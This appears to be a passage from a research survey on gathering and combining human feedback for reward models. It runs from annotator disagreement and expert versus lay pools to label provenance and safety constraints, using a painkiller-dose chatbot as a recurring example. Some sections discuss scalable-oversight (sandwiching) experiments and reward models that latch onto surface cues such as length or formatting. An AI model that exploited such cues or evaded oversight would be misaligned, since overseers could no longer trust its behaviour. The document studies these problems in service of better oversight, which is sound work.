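In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested the idea on real disagreements, using the individual labels from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They measured how often each reward model predicted people's choices and how well it identified pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. The second measure, AUROC, is the probability that the model rates a random disputed pair as more disputed than a random pair they agreed on, so guessing scores 0.5.

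| Reward model | MultiPref: choices | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: choices | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Bell curves, 2023 method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Bell curves, using ties and strength | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Probabilities for each point on the rating scale | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

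The Bradley-Terry models did slightly worse than guessing at spotting disputes, even when they learned from every label. The 2023 method did a little better than guessing but became much worse at predicting choices. Zhang and colleagues recovered that accuracy by training on ties and on whether each preference was slight or strong, which the 2023 method had discarded. The model that learned from everyone's separate ratings was the best at spotting disputes. These results are good evidence for keeping the original labels, although an AUROC of 0.648 is still weak for a detector.

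Choices alone can't show how wide the ranges are, because the predicted probabilities stay the same if every mean and every spread in the formula becomes ten times as large. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) proved in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that two rough labels per answer, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good, are enough to determine both the mean and the spread. For example, if those two thresholds are at 0 and 1 on the reward scale, and 84 percent of people find an answer acceptable while 50 percent find it good, its mean and spread must both be about 1.

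The method improved reward models on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. However, the rough labels came from other reward models and LLM judges, so the information they add may carry those models' biases.

A bell curve is also the wrong shape for some disagreements. The users who like answer A and the pharmacists who reject it form two clusters, and a bell curve has to cover both with a single peak. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) presents a reward model that predicts score distributions that can have several peaks. Multiple peaks appeared more often on examples where people disagreed strongly or split into camps.

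### Opposed preferences and surface cues

A reward model trained on conflicting labels may learn something that neither group meant to teach. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. In early experiments, they noticed that mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to make reward models rely on misleading cues, such as text formatting. This is only weak evidence, because they give no figures and describe the observation as under-studied.

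The effect is plausible, though. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset reward warmth at the expense of accuracy, and the other half reward accuracy at the expense of warmth. Across the whole dataset, neither quality predicts the winner. If the winning answer has more bullet points in 60 percent of the pairs in both halves, counting bullet points becomes the best way to predict the winner. Liu and colleagues found they could avoid the problem by writing down in advance what each pair's label was meant to reward, which let them keep conflicting pairs separate.

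Research on robots also suggests that a single reward fits conflicting annotators poorly. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model with four specialised parts and combines their scores differently for each recording of a robot's movements. Robots trained with this model had the best average results in all three groups of tasks, but no method was best on every task.

### When pooling helps

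The best argument for pooling is that it gives a developer more data. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) shows that if a share *p* of a population prefers answer A, and *m* people drawn at random from it each give one label, the variance of the estimated share is *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. With *p* near one half, the typical error is about 5 percentage points for 100 labels and 1.6 points for 1,000. Random slips, such as careless clicks, largely cancel out.

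A developer who wants to know what pharmacists think may therefore get a more accurate estimate by including users, provided the two groups have similar views. Adding 900 users to 100 pharmacists moves the estimate nine tenths of the way from the pharmacists' view to the users'. With *p* near one half, the extra precision outweighs that bias as long as the groups' true shares differ by less than about 5 points. Pooling is therefore sensible for the storage question, where they differ by less than 1 point, but not for the dose question, where they differ by 55.

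Many comparisons probably resemble the storage question. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that pooling recovers the right signal when annotators understand the question in the same way, hold stable views and can express them through the interface. These conditions are probably common when one answer is clearly better. In MultiPref, crowdworkers and experts disagreed about individual answers but produced the same ranking of models.

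Pooling more labels can average out random slips but not differences in taste, since no single answer length, for example, will suit everyone. Zhang and colleagues examined 50 disputed pairs of answers from each of their datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Answer length contributed to the disagreement in 38 percent of the MultiPref pairs and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs, vague prompts in 20 and 22 percent, and errors in the answers, which some annotators may have missed or judged less serious, in 14 and 24 percent.

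The Skywork reward models are the strongest practical evidence for pooling. The 8-billion-parameter version, trained on 26 million preference pairs from many sources, beat all earlier open reward models on seven benchmarks. However, the gains depended on selecting the pairs carefully. In tests on an early version of the data, adding 12 million unselected pairs brought almost no improvement, while a model trained on about 290,000 selected pairs beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

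Liu and colleagues selected the pairs by having annotators check a small share against written guidelines for each pair, then using reward models and LLM judges to filter the rest. About three quarters of the pairs concerned objective matters, where one set of guidelines can serve everyone. The researchers acknowledge that the procedure may not fully capture minority preferences. In a pool like this, the pharmacists' 95 votes for B would probably prevail only if the guideline for that pair told annotators to check the dose.

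## Collecting feedback so that its kinds stay separate

Before collecting labels about painkiller doses, a developer has to decide what the labels are for. That purpose determines whom to recruit, what to ask them, and how to check and combine their answers.

### The annotator's role

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles for annotators. In the extension role, annotators decide new cases as the chatbot's designers would, because the designers don't have time to decide them all. In the evidence role, annotators help the designers learn a fact, or what a community believes or prefers. In the authority role, annotators settle a question because of who they are, as voters do, and their decision gives the designers a reason to act even if they disagree with it.

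Coyne would use factual evidence to judge whether a medication dose is correct. He would leave tone mostly to the designers, since a company has a stake in how its product talks to people. Whether a chatbot should reproduce offensive words from popular music depends on community standards, so annotators serve as evidence of those standards. He would ask a representative group with authority to decide whether the chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer.

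| Role | Whom to recruit | Sample question | Quality check | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Match with the designers' own labels | Usually one verdict |
| Evidence about a fact | People with the relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, is this true?" | Agreement between annotators | Usually one verdict |
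| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Neither of the above | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Neither of the above | Whatever is fair, often majority rule |

A way of screening raters that suits one role can ruin the results in another. OpenAI screened its InstructGPT contractors partly by how often they agreed with the researchers, and tended to reject those who agreed less than 75 percent of the time. That was reasonable, because the researchers said they were fitting the model to their own preferences. But suppose 30 percent of the public finds a certain joke offensive and the designers do not. If the designers use the same screen on a pool meant to represent the public, they will remove many of the people who object, and the survey will show that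 hardly anyone minds, a problem Coyne calls self-defeat.

Agreement thresholds can have the same effect. For part of *HPSv3* (2025), a dataset of preferences between images, 9 to 19 experts scored each image and the developers set an agreement threshold of 0.9. A threshold that high makes sense for detecting a fault, such as a hand with six fingers, but if the aim is to learn what people find beautiful, it favours images on which tastes happen to agree.

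Vague instructions cause a different problem by letting each annotator choose a role. OpenAI told its contractors to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying whose idea of harm to apply. One contractor may have applied company policy, another her own conscience, and a third his guess about public opinion. Coyne suspects such mixtures partly explain why annotators often disagree.

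Some of these roles can be combined. A jury's verdict carries weight both as evidence, because jurors tend to find the truth, and as authority, because the court picked them at random. Extension and evidence can also be combined. If the designers only want the correct dose, the best way to carry out their wishes is to hire pharmacists and not overrule them.

Authority is the hardest role to create. Coyne argues that a lone annotator has none, and that even a representative group has it only if the company agrees to be bound by the group's decisions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, which 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India produced. Their instructions were to follow their own opinion instead of an outside rubric, which suits a survey of opinion. But a company that downloads the data has no obligation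 to act on it, so in Coyne's terms these annotators supply evidence. A company that announced "the public decided" while keeping the power to overrule the public would shift blame for the chatbot's behaviour onto people who never controlled it.

Coyne mainly recommends a separate pipeline for each quality, with its own annotators, questions and checks. He concedes that someone still has to decide what to do when the pipelines conflict. If users prefer the warm painkiller answer and pharmacists reject it, having clean data from both groups doesn't determine which answer the chatbot should give.

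He replies that every method that ends in a single reward has to weigh one quality against another, even if nobody notices. For example, the hiring budget set the weights when the pooled votes of 900 users and 100 pharmacists favoured the wrong dose. He adds that the designers can assign the conflict itself to one of the three roles. This doesn't solve the problem, because someone must still choose the role, and that will usually be the designers. But a written decision that warmth can never make up for a wrong dose is easier to defend or challenge than a ratio that nobody chose.

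### One question for each quality

In 2022, DeepMind's researchers trained a chatbot called Sparrow with two kinds of human judgment. Annotators chose the answer they preferred, and they also checked whether answers broke particular rules, such as those against making threats or offering financial advice. Asking about each rule separately gave the researchers more targeted judgments and let them train a reward model that takes the rule as part of its input.

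For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected helpfulness and harmlessness data through two versions of one interface. In the helpfulness version, crowdworkers asked for help with a task and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In the harmlessness version, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. Three rounds of collection produced about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

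Reward models trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other, because a reply that helps with a bank robbery is both helpful and harmful. A single label for "better" would have hidden this conflict. Keeping the labels separate also let Anthropic later, for *Constitutional AI* (2022), start from an assistant trained only to be helpful and teach it harmlessness with feedback from an AI.

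The harmfulness question had a flaw. The reply a crowdworker chose became the next turn of the conversation, so conversations in this version kept getting worse. The data covered bad behaviour thoroughly but contained few examples of handling a difficult request well. Bai and colleagues warn others about this problem and recommend asking for the better reply in both versions. The wording of a question can therefore affect which answers annotators see next, as well as how they judge the current ones.

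The researchers did not ask crowdworkers a separate question about honesty. The instructions included honesty under helpfulness, and the researchers did not expect crowdworkers to check many facts. The crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. A separate question about accuracy would have revealed the lack of fact-checking but not corrected it, because the same people would have answered without checking. For the painkiller dose, the developer needs both a separate question about accuracy and a different annotator who will check the dose.

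The best evidence that separate questions improve the trained model comes from *Safe RLHF* (2023). When crowdworkers judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed with one another 69.0 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 percent on safety, compared with 61.7 percent when they gave one overall preference. A model trained on the overall preferences became clearly more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than that of the model trained on separate labels. The separate labels may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers also switched to a method that adjusts the weight on safety during training. Coyne cites another project in which labels for each aspect of an answer produced better results than overall labels.

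Asking separate questions doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators compared pieces of writing overall and on several qualities, such as how engaging they were. Agreement averaged only 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance. The researchers found that annotators gave the qualities different weights in their overall choice. That can explain why they disagreed about which text was better overall, but not about which was more engaging. Annotators may disagree on questions like the second because their tastes differ or because the question is too vague.

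The developer should also check whether the extra questions add information. For *SpeechCritic* (2026), people compared speech samples on five qualities and overall. A flexible formula based on the five qualities predicted the overall majority 92.1 percent of the time, and adding up the votes on those qualities did about as well. On a set of English–Spanish comparisons, where annotators agreed less, the sum was right 82.6 percent of the time. Either the five questions cover most of what people care about, or people formed a general impression and based all five answers on it. Giving each question to different annotators would show which, but it would require up to six times as many people per item.

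A developer could use comparisons for qualities that are hard to define and scores for those with clear criteria. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged the same images both by scoring them and by comparing them. Comparisons produced more consistent orderings for nearly every quality and category. The advantage was largest for overall quality and artistic conception and smallest for colouring, which is probably the easiest to define.

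### Asking for an opinion, a fact or a verdict

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between asking annotators for their own views (descriptive) and asking them to apply a given rule (prescriptive). A researcher studying what people consider hateful needs descriptive labels, while a social media company enforcing its policy needs prescriptive ones. Many datasets do neither properly, so their labels are poor evidence of what people think or how any rule applies.

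To show the difference, the researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Question | Guidance | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
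| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two annotators. The middle row shows that asking about "criteria" did almost nothing until annotators could read the criteria in detail. Telling annotators to judge a medical answer "by professional standards" will probably achieve just as little unless the developer writes the standards down.

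Detailed guidelines take knowledge and time to write, and they never cover every case. The Facebook guidelines that a whistleblower leaked in 2021 filled 300 pages. High agreement among annotators doesn't make a rule right, but because the rule is written down, anyone can read it and object. Asking for personal views avoids the work of writing detailed guidelines but requires far more people. Röttger and colleagues mention a study of toxic language that collected views from 641 annotators but had the resources to cover only 15 examples.

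Annotators may not answer honestly even when asked for their personal views. Munir and colleagues report that data workers often put what the client seems to want ahead of their own view, because they fear losing pay. A developer who wants opinions should therefore ensure that no answer reduces annotators' pay, and tell them so.

Asking for a fact and asking for a verdict can also produce different labels. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and rules for an online forum. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, the researchers took 2,000 images or comments and had 20 crowdworkers from each of two groups judge each item. One group said whether each feature was present without seeing the rule, and the researchers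 counted a violation if any feature was. The other group read the rule and said whether the item broke it.

The share of people whose answers amounted to a violation differed between the two methods, though logically it should have been the same. The average difference was about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments, and about 20 for meals and pets. The factual questions usually produced more answers that amounted to a violation. For 37.8 percent of meals, the difference was too large to put down to chance.

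Counting a violation whenever one of three features is present magnifies mistakes. If annotators wrongly report each feature 10 percent of the time, independently, they will mark about 27 percent of harmless items as violations. That can't be the full explanation, because people who knew they were judging a violation also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often. Telling the factual group what the judgment was about, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, was not enough to remove the difference either. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer could get someone into trouble.

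Models trained on the factual labels predicted people's verdicts less accurately than models trained on the verdicts themselves, and they found too many violations. Using factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20 to 40 percent of the labels or discarding 50 to 95 percent of the data. The test used verdicts as the correct answers, which favours models trained on verdicts, but that is the right test for a system meant to judge as people do.

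Röttger and colleagues use "descriptive" for questions that ask for a personal view, while Balagopalan and colleagues use it for questions that ask whether a feature is present. In the painkiller example, a developer could ask at least three questions: whether the user likes answer A, whether A gives more than the maximum dose, and whether A is too dangerous to show a patient. A developer who needs the last judgment should ask for it directly and keep the factual answer beside it as the reason. For example, the ratings that fixed rules produced from clinicians' forms about suicide risk may have been harsher than the clinicians' own verdicts would have been. A sample of direct verdicts would show whether they were.

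### Giving the same items to several people

To compare experts with crowdworkers, a developer needs labels from both groups on the same items. The MultiPref dataset provides these. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses MultiPref to train reward models, the experts had a graduate degree in the relevant field, and all 227 annotators recorded separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, as well as how strong their preference was. A researcher can therefore check whether the two groups differ more about truthfulness than about helpfulness.

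Jha tried to compare pools in two other well-known datasets and could not. Each conversation in PRISM was assigned to one participant, so no items had labels from two pools. The version of HelpSteer2 he examined contained only combined scores for each answer, with no record of who gave them. Even with the individual scores, he would have needed to know who gave each one to assign it to a pool.

MultiPref still lacks a second pair of crowdworkers on each item, the control that Jha's comparison needed. A developer can add this control by giving each shared item to four lay raters.

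The shared items can be a small random sample. Suppose a lay label costs $1 and an expert label costs $20. Having two experts judge all 10,000 items in a dataset would cost $400,000, while having two experts and four lay raters judge 500 of them would cost $22,000. If the two pools reach opposite verdicts on about 10 percent of items, a sample of 500 estimates that rate to within about 2.6 percentage points. Choosing interesting or difficult items instead of a random sample would exaggerate the difference between the pools.

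Shared items can also show whether small panels are reliable. Most comparisons in *SpeechCritic* have three annotations, but 30 of them have 20, so the researchers could check how well a majority of three matches a larger panel. Thirty items can reveal a serious problem, though they are too few to measure a small one.

To run the consistency tests that Ghafouri and colleagues describe, a developer has to schedule the repeated and reworded items in advance and record who judged each one. Repeating 5 percent of items adds about 5 percent to the cost of labelling. The harder part is getting the same people to come back, especially when they are anonymous users rather than a standing team of pharmacists.

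Recording how annotators read can help explain inconsistent labels. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) used mouse tracking to follow which parts of a prompt and its two answers annotators looked at. Annotators agreed more when they reread parts of the text, and less when they took long, winding paths through it. Slow labels may come from the hardest items, where careful people also disagree, so slowness alone may not be a good reason to discard a label.

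### Deciding what experts should see

Experts can't judge everything, so many developers will want to send them only the items where their judgment makes a difference. If lay raters go first and experts see only the items the raters disagree about, the painkiller question could fail to reach an expert. Nearly all the raters might like the kind answer with the wrong dose, which would make the item look settled.

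Nor does it help much to look for closely matched answers. Jha sorted the MultiPref comparisons into three groups by how far apart the two models were in quality. The experts' majority label differed from the crowdworkers' on 48.1, 50.3 and 51.4 percent of comparisons in the three groups, so the gap in quality was almost useless for predicting where the pools would differ. (These figures are higher than those for unanimous pools because they include items on which a pool was split.)

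Sorting by subject is more promising. For the Skywork reward models, Liu and colleagues had language models tag each preference pair with its type of task, how objective and how controversial it was, the qualities a good answer should have, and a guideline for judging it. People who checked 500 of the tagged pairs rated the qualities and guidelines above 4 out of 5 on average. A developer could use such tags to send objective medical questions to pharmacists and controversial ones to a representative sample.

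Any filter will miss some items, so experts should also check a random sample of those it did not flag. Suppose a filter flags 1,000 of 10,000 items as medical, and experts check 300 of the other 9,000. If they overturn 6 of the 300 lay labels, or 2 percent, about 180 of the 9,000 unflagged items probably have wrong labels. The developer can use this estimate to decide whether a better filter is worth the money.

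Some tasks are too broad for any one specialist. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to test a model with labels that only rule out wrong answers. In the simplest case, each question has *K* possible answers and a specialist rules out one of the wrong ones at random. If *m* is the share of questions on which the model gives the ruled-out answer, then

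$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - (K - 1)\,m$$

With five possible diagnoses, a model that gives the ruled-out diagnosis 5 percent of the time is right about 80 percent of the time. This estimate depends on how specialists pick the answer they rule out. If they tend to reject the most absurd diagnosis, even a poor model will rarely choose it, and the formula will overestimate the model's accuracy.

Cheap feedback can improve a model even where expert feedback works better. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025), a model learned mathematics from written comments in the style of either a casual user or a professional reviewer. Training on the casual comments gave accuracy 2.5 points lower than training on the professional ones, but 5.8 points higher than the untrained model. The paper suggests using user comments widely and saving professional comments for targeted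 improvements. However, GPT-5-nano wrote both kinds of comment in a single response, so the "user" knew as much mathematics as the "professional". Comments from real users who lack the relevant knowledge, such as the correct dose of a drug, would probably be much less useful.

Methods for getting more out of a small amount of expert feedback may also matter less as models improve. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tested several ways to turn an expert's written comments into a reward model. They helped a small model, Qwen3-8B. With the stronger Haiku 4.5, methods that put the comments in the reward model's prompt generally did no better than a prompt without them. A language model again stood in for the expert, and the experiments covered only two tasks.

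### Keeping some expert labels out of training

A developer can hold back some expert labels from training and use them to check whether the cheaper labels are good enough. Training on every expert label leaves no independent way to check. Held-back expert judgment is also central to sandwiching, a type of experiment that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 to study how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In these experiments, non-experts supervise a model that is more capable than they are but less capable than the experts who check the result.

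*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) sets out the procedure. The non-experts try to make the model perform a task reliably, without help from experts or anything experts have written. They can question the model, compare several of its answers or have it argue both sides. When the non-experts are satisfied, the experts judge the result against what careful expert supervision would have achieved. If it falls short, the researchers change the method and start again. For the painkiller chatbot, lay raters would try to identify the safe answers with the model's help, and pharmacists would check their work only at the end.

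In the team's own, simpler experiment, participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One group of five people answered 100 specialised exam questions. Another group of five answered 100 questions about short stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. The model often made mistakes, but people working with it scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did without it.

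These results leave out one person from each group, who did far better than the others without help (84 percent against 57 on the exam questions, and 89 against 49 on the stories). The researchers had a reason to exclude them, since the experiment requires people who lack the relevant knowledge or skill, but the exclusion leaves only four people per task. The gain is therefore encouraging evidence that non-experts can produce better labels with an unreliable assistant, but weak evidence of how large the gain would be elsewhere. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses the same division of roles for software projects, where the expert judges the outcome but never does the task.

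If a developer trains twenty versions of a chatbot and releases the one that scores best on the pharmacists' held-back labels, that score will overstate how good the chatbot is, because the labels helped choose it. The developer should keep a second set of labels for the final check. The pharmacists should also judge each answer before they see a model's label for it, because Munir and colleagues found that people who check a machine's label tend to confirm it if it looks plausible.

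### A record for each label

All of these designs depend on knowing where each label came from, so each label needs a provenance record, which is data about its origin. *VIDS* (2026), a standard for datasets of medical scans, offers a model. Its sample record, for an outline of a nodule on a CT scan, gives the radiologist's ID and qualifications, the software, the date and the time the work took (18 minutes). The standard also has fields for a reviewer's identity, decision and confidence. VIDS requires only that a record identify the annotator and give either a date or a tool, on the theory that readers will notice what is missing and ask.

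Language datasets need more information about the question annotators were asked. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) proposes a form that states whether the annotators were experts, whether there was one or several, and whether they received instructions and examples. This is enough to describe a dataset as a whole, but not to tell a pharmacist's label from a user's within it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) has annotators record which guideline they applied to each item.

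The table shows an invented record for one pharmacist's judgment of the two painkiller answers.

| Field | Entry | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Painkiller question 17, exact text of A and B | Comparing everyone's labels for the same answers |
| Annotator | Ph-04 | Measuring this person's consistency, strictness and accuracy |
| Pool | Licensed hospital pharmacists, 8 years' experience | Comparing pharmacists with users |
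| Recruitment | Hired through a professional body | Judging whom the pool can represent |
| Role | Evidence about a fact | Choosing how to check and combine the labels |
| Question | "Which answer gives the correct daily maximum for a healthy adult?" | Keeping this label apart from preferences |
| Options | A, B, both, neither, can't tell | Telling a real choice from a forced one |
| Label | B | Training or testing |
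| Order shown | A first | Detecting a habit of picking the first answer |
| Guideline | Dosing guide, version 3, rule 2 | Finding the labels to redo if rule 2 changes |
| Source checked | National formulary, March 2026 edition | Finding labels that rest on an outdated reference |
| Session | 14 March 2026, first viewing, 95 seconds | Comparing with a later repeat and spotting rushed work |
| Review | Second pharmacist agreed, original label kept | Measuring disagreement before any discussion |
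| Use | Final test only | Keeping the label out of training |

The most valuable of these fields are the item, annotator, pool and exact question, because nobody can reconstruct them later from the label. Software can save the dosing rule and the order of the answers automatically. The pharmacist has to type in the source she checked, which takes time on every item, so the source is worth requiring only for factual questions.

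An annotator's ID is useful only if that person has labelled enough items. To learn how strict or reliable Ph-04 is, the developer needs dozens of her labels, and many should be for items that others also judged. The median annotator for Community Alignment completed 67 comparisons, which is enough for at least a rough estimate. *REALM* (2026) uses annotators' IDs during training to estimate each person's expertise.

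Detailed records can also reveal who an annotator is. In a small pool, "Hospital pharmacist, 8 years' experience, hired in March" may identify one person, and she may be less frank if her employer can read her labels. The developer can publish her code, Ph-04, and the name of the pool, and restrict access to the rest. Removing the code too would protect her a little more, but nobody could then tell whether ten labels came from ten pharmacists or from one.

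## Training on several kinds of feedback at once

Good records distinguish pharmacists' labels from users' labels, but both train the same model. Each training step updates the model's parameters once, so the developer must decide how to combine the two groups' scores in that update.

### A weighted sum

The simplest method is to train one reward model on each kind of feedback and add their scores:

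$$r(x, y) = w \, r_u(x, y) + (1 - w) \, r_e(x, y)$$

Here *r*ᵤ is the score from the users' reward model, *r*ₑ is the score from the experts' model, and *w* is the users' share of the weight.

Suppose both models score answers from 0 to 10. The chatbot can give answer A, which is warm but recommends twice the safe dose, or B, which is curt but correct. It can also write a new answer, D, which is warm and gives the correct dose, but in a long paragraph where a patient might miss it. The last three columns compare ways of choosing among these answers.

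| Answer | Users' score | Pharmacists' score | Sum with 90% of the weight on users | Best liked, with at least 7 from pharmacists | Pharmacists' score first, users' score to break ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | **8.3** | Rejected | Third |
| D | 8 | 7 | 7.9 | **8** | Second |
| B | 5 | 9 | 5.4 | 5 | **First** |

Each method selects a different answer. The sum, weighted 9 to 1 like the pool of 900 users and 100 pharmacists, selects the dangerous one.

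In a weighted sum, users' scores offset pharmacists' scores at a fixed rate. With 90 percent of the weight on users, one extra point from them makes up for nine points lost with pharmacists, even if those nine points separate a safe dose from an overdose. B has the highest sum when users get less than 40 percent of the weight, D when they get between 40 and 83 percent, and A when they get more.

The weights also mean little unless the scores have a similar spread. If a developer weighted Nvidia's two reward models equally, the one trained on choices would determine nearly all of the total, because its scores vary much more widely than those of the one trained on ratings. A sum has the advantage that improving either score raises the total, so training always has a direction to follow.

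### Six kinds of feedback in simulation

Metz and colleagues tested a sum of this kind in their study of simulated control tasks. They generated six types of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (a score for a whole group of similar situations and actions) and comparisons between descriptions. They trained a separate reward model on each type, usually with 10,000 examples, and then trained agents on each model alone across ten environments.

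In many environments, other types of feedback matched or beat comparisons, the standard choice for language models. Descriptions generally did best, though demonstrations did better in a swimming task. Descriptions also held up best when the researchers added errors to the feedback, but people would find them hard to give. A reward model's correlation with the true reward predicted poorly how well an agent trained with that model would perform.

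The researchers then combined the six models in two ways, by taking a plain average and by giving more weight to the models that were more certain of their predictions. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal, the combination matched the best single type of feedback. In Walker2d, a two-legged walker, it did no better than the average single type, and sometimes worse. Preliminary tests suggested that a few well-chosen types work better together than all six.

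These results provide little evidence about combining feedback from users and pharmacists, because a program generated all the feedback and every type came from the same true reward, either directly or through agents trained on it. The six types could therefore contain different errors but could not reflect different goals. Metz and colleagues leave language models to future work.

Weighting by certainty could even do harm with real annotators, because a reward model trained on 900 users' labels will usually have lower uncertainty than one trained on 100 pharmacists' labels. The method would give the users more weight, as the pooled dataset did.

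### A minimum expert score

A developer can instead set a minimum expert score, τ, and use the users' score only for answers that reach it:

$$r(x, y) = \begin{cases} r_u(x, y) & \text{if } r_e(x, y) \geq \tau \\ \text{a fixed low score} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Answer A now gets a low score however warm it is. But safety beyond the minimum earns no credit, which is why D beats B in the table. Training can also stall when all the model's answers to a prompt fall below the minimum, because they get the same low score and the model can't learn which came closest to passing.

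A gate also needs an expert score with a fixed meaning, and choices between answers can't provide one. *Safe RLHF* addresses this by having crowdworkers label harm in two ways. They said which of two answers was more harmful, and marked each answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The researchers trained a cost model on both labels, so that a cost above zero means unsafe and below zero means safe. In later rounds the cost model classified about 85 percent of answers correctly, so even a well-defined gate lets some unsafe answers through and blocks some safe ones.

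The researchers first wrote the goal as a limit on every answer, but guaranteeing that is hard with reinforcement learning. They settled for a limit on the average cost. In the notation of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), a later paper on the same problem, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[c(x, y)\right] \leq d$$

where *r* is the helpfulness score, *c* the cost and *d* the limit. To solve this, the developer turns it into a sum with a weight that moves:

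$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y) - \lambda \left(c(x, y) - d\right)\right]$$

λ rises while the model's average cost is above the limit, so harm counts for more, and shrinks once the average falls below it, so helpfulness counts for more. The developer no longer chooses the weight, but still has to choose *d*.

The researchers compared this with seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality but worsened the other. Moderate weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4, which judged the answers, still favoured the model trained with the moving weight. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the researchers' own test prompts fell from 53 to 2.5 percent, and human judges also found the final model much more helpful. These gains were not due to the moving weight alone, because training started from Alpaca-7B, a weak model with much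 room to improve, and each round also added new data.

A limit on average cost can still allow a few very harmful answers. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is about −0.5, which meets a limit of zero. A painkiller chatbot could occasionally recommend an overdose and still meet the limit by giving many harmless replies about storing tablets. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several later methods, including one that replaces the average with a high-confidence guarantee of safety. Its own method leaves the trained model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model is writing, which would let a developer change the balance without retraining.

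### A strict order of criteria

Some qualities should never be traded at all. A developer can rank the criteria and let the first one on which two answers differ decide the comparison. If *k* is 1 for a correct dose and 0 for a wrong one, and *u* is the users' score, this amounts to

$$r(x, y) = M \, k(x, y) + u(x, y)$$

with *M* larger than any possible difference in *u*. Both D and B give the correct dose, so they tie on *k* and users choose D.

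In the table above, B ranked first under the strict order because the pharmacists' score had eleven levels. Two answers rarely tie on a scale that fine, so the users' opinion almost never affects the result. A strict order therefore works best when the first criterion has only a few levels and the differences between them matter to the reader.

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, used a strict order to build training data for legal questions. They took 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, and gave four language models ten passages from a legal manual for each. In half of the cases they had removed the passage that contained the answer. When the passages were sufficient, the researchers compared answers on four criteria in this order:

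1. Whether the model tried to answer.
2. Whether the passages supported the answer.
3. Whether the answer was correct.
4. Whether it was complete.

When the passages were insufficient, only the first criterion applied, and the answer that declined won.

This order puts support from the passages above correctness, so a fully supported answer that reaches the wrong legal conclusion ranks above a correct answer with weaker support. That is defensible for a tool whose users will check the cited law, but a pharmacist would probably want the answer with the correct dose to rank first, even if the passages supported it less well. Choosing the order of the criteria therefore requires a judgment about the product, just as choosing weights would.

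The researchers discarded ties, which left 1,220 of the 3,600 comparisons. The remaining pairs count equally in training, whether one answer invented a five-year prison sentence or left out a qualification.

Models still learned a surface cue despite the strict order. Refusals are usually shorter than wrong answers, and complete answers can be longer than incomplete ones, so models could use length to judge quality. Training Ministral-8B on the legal pairs raised its accuracy on the legal test from 59.3 to only 61.9 percent. After the researchers rewrote answers to make their lengths similar, accuracy rose to 81.8 percent, or 84.9 percent with general pairs added.

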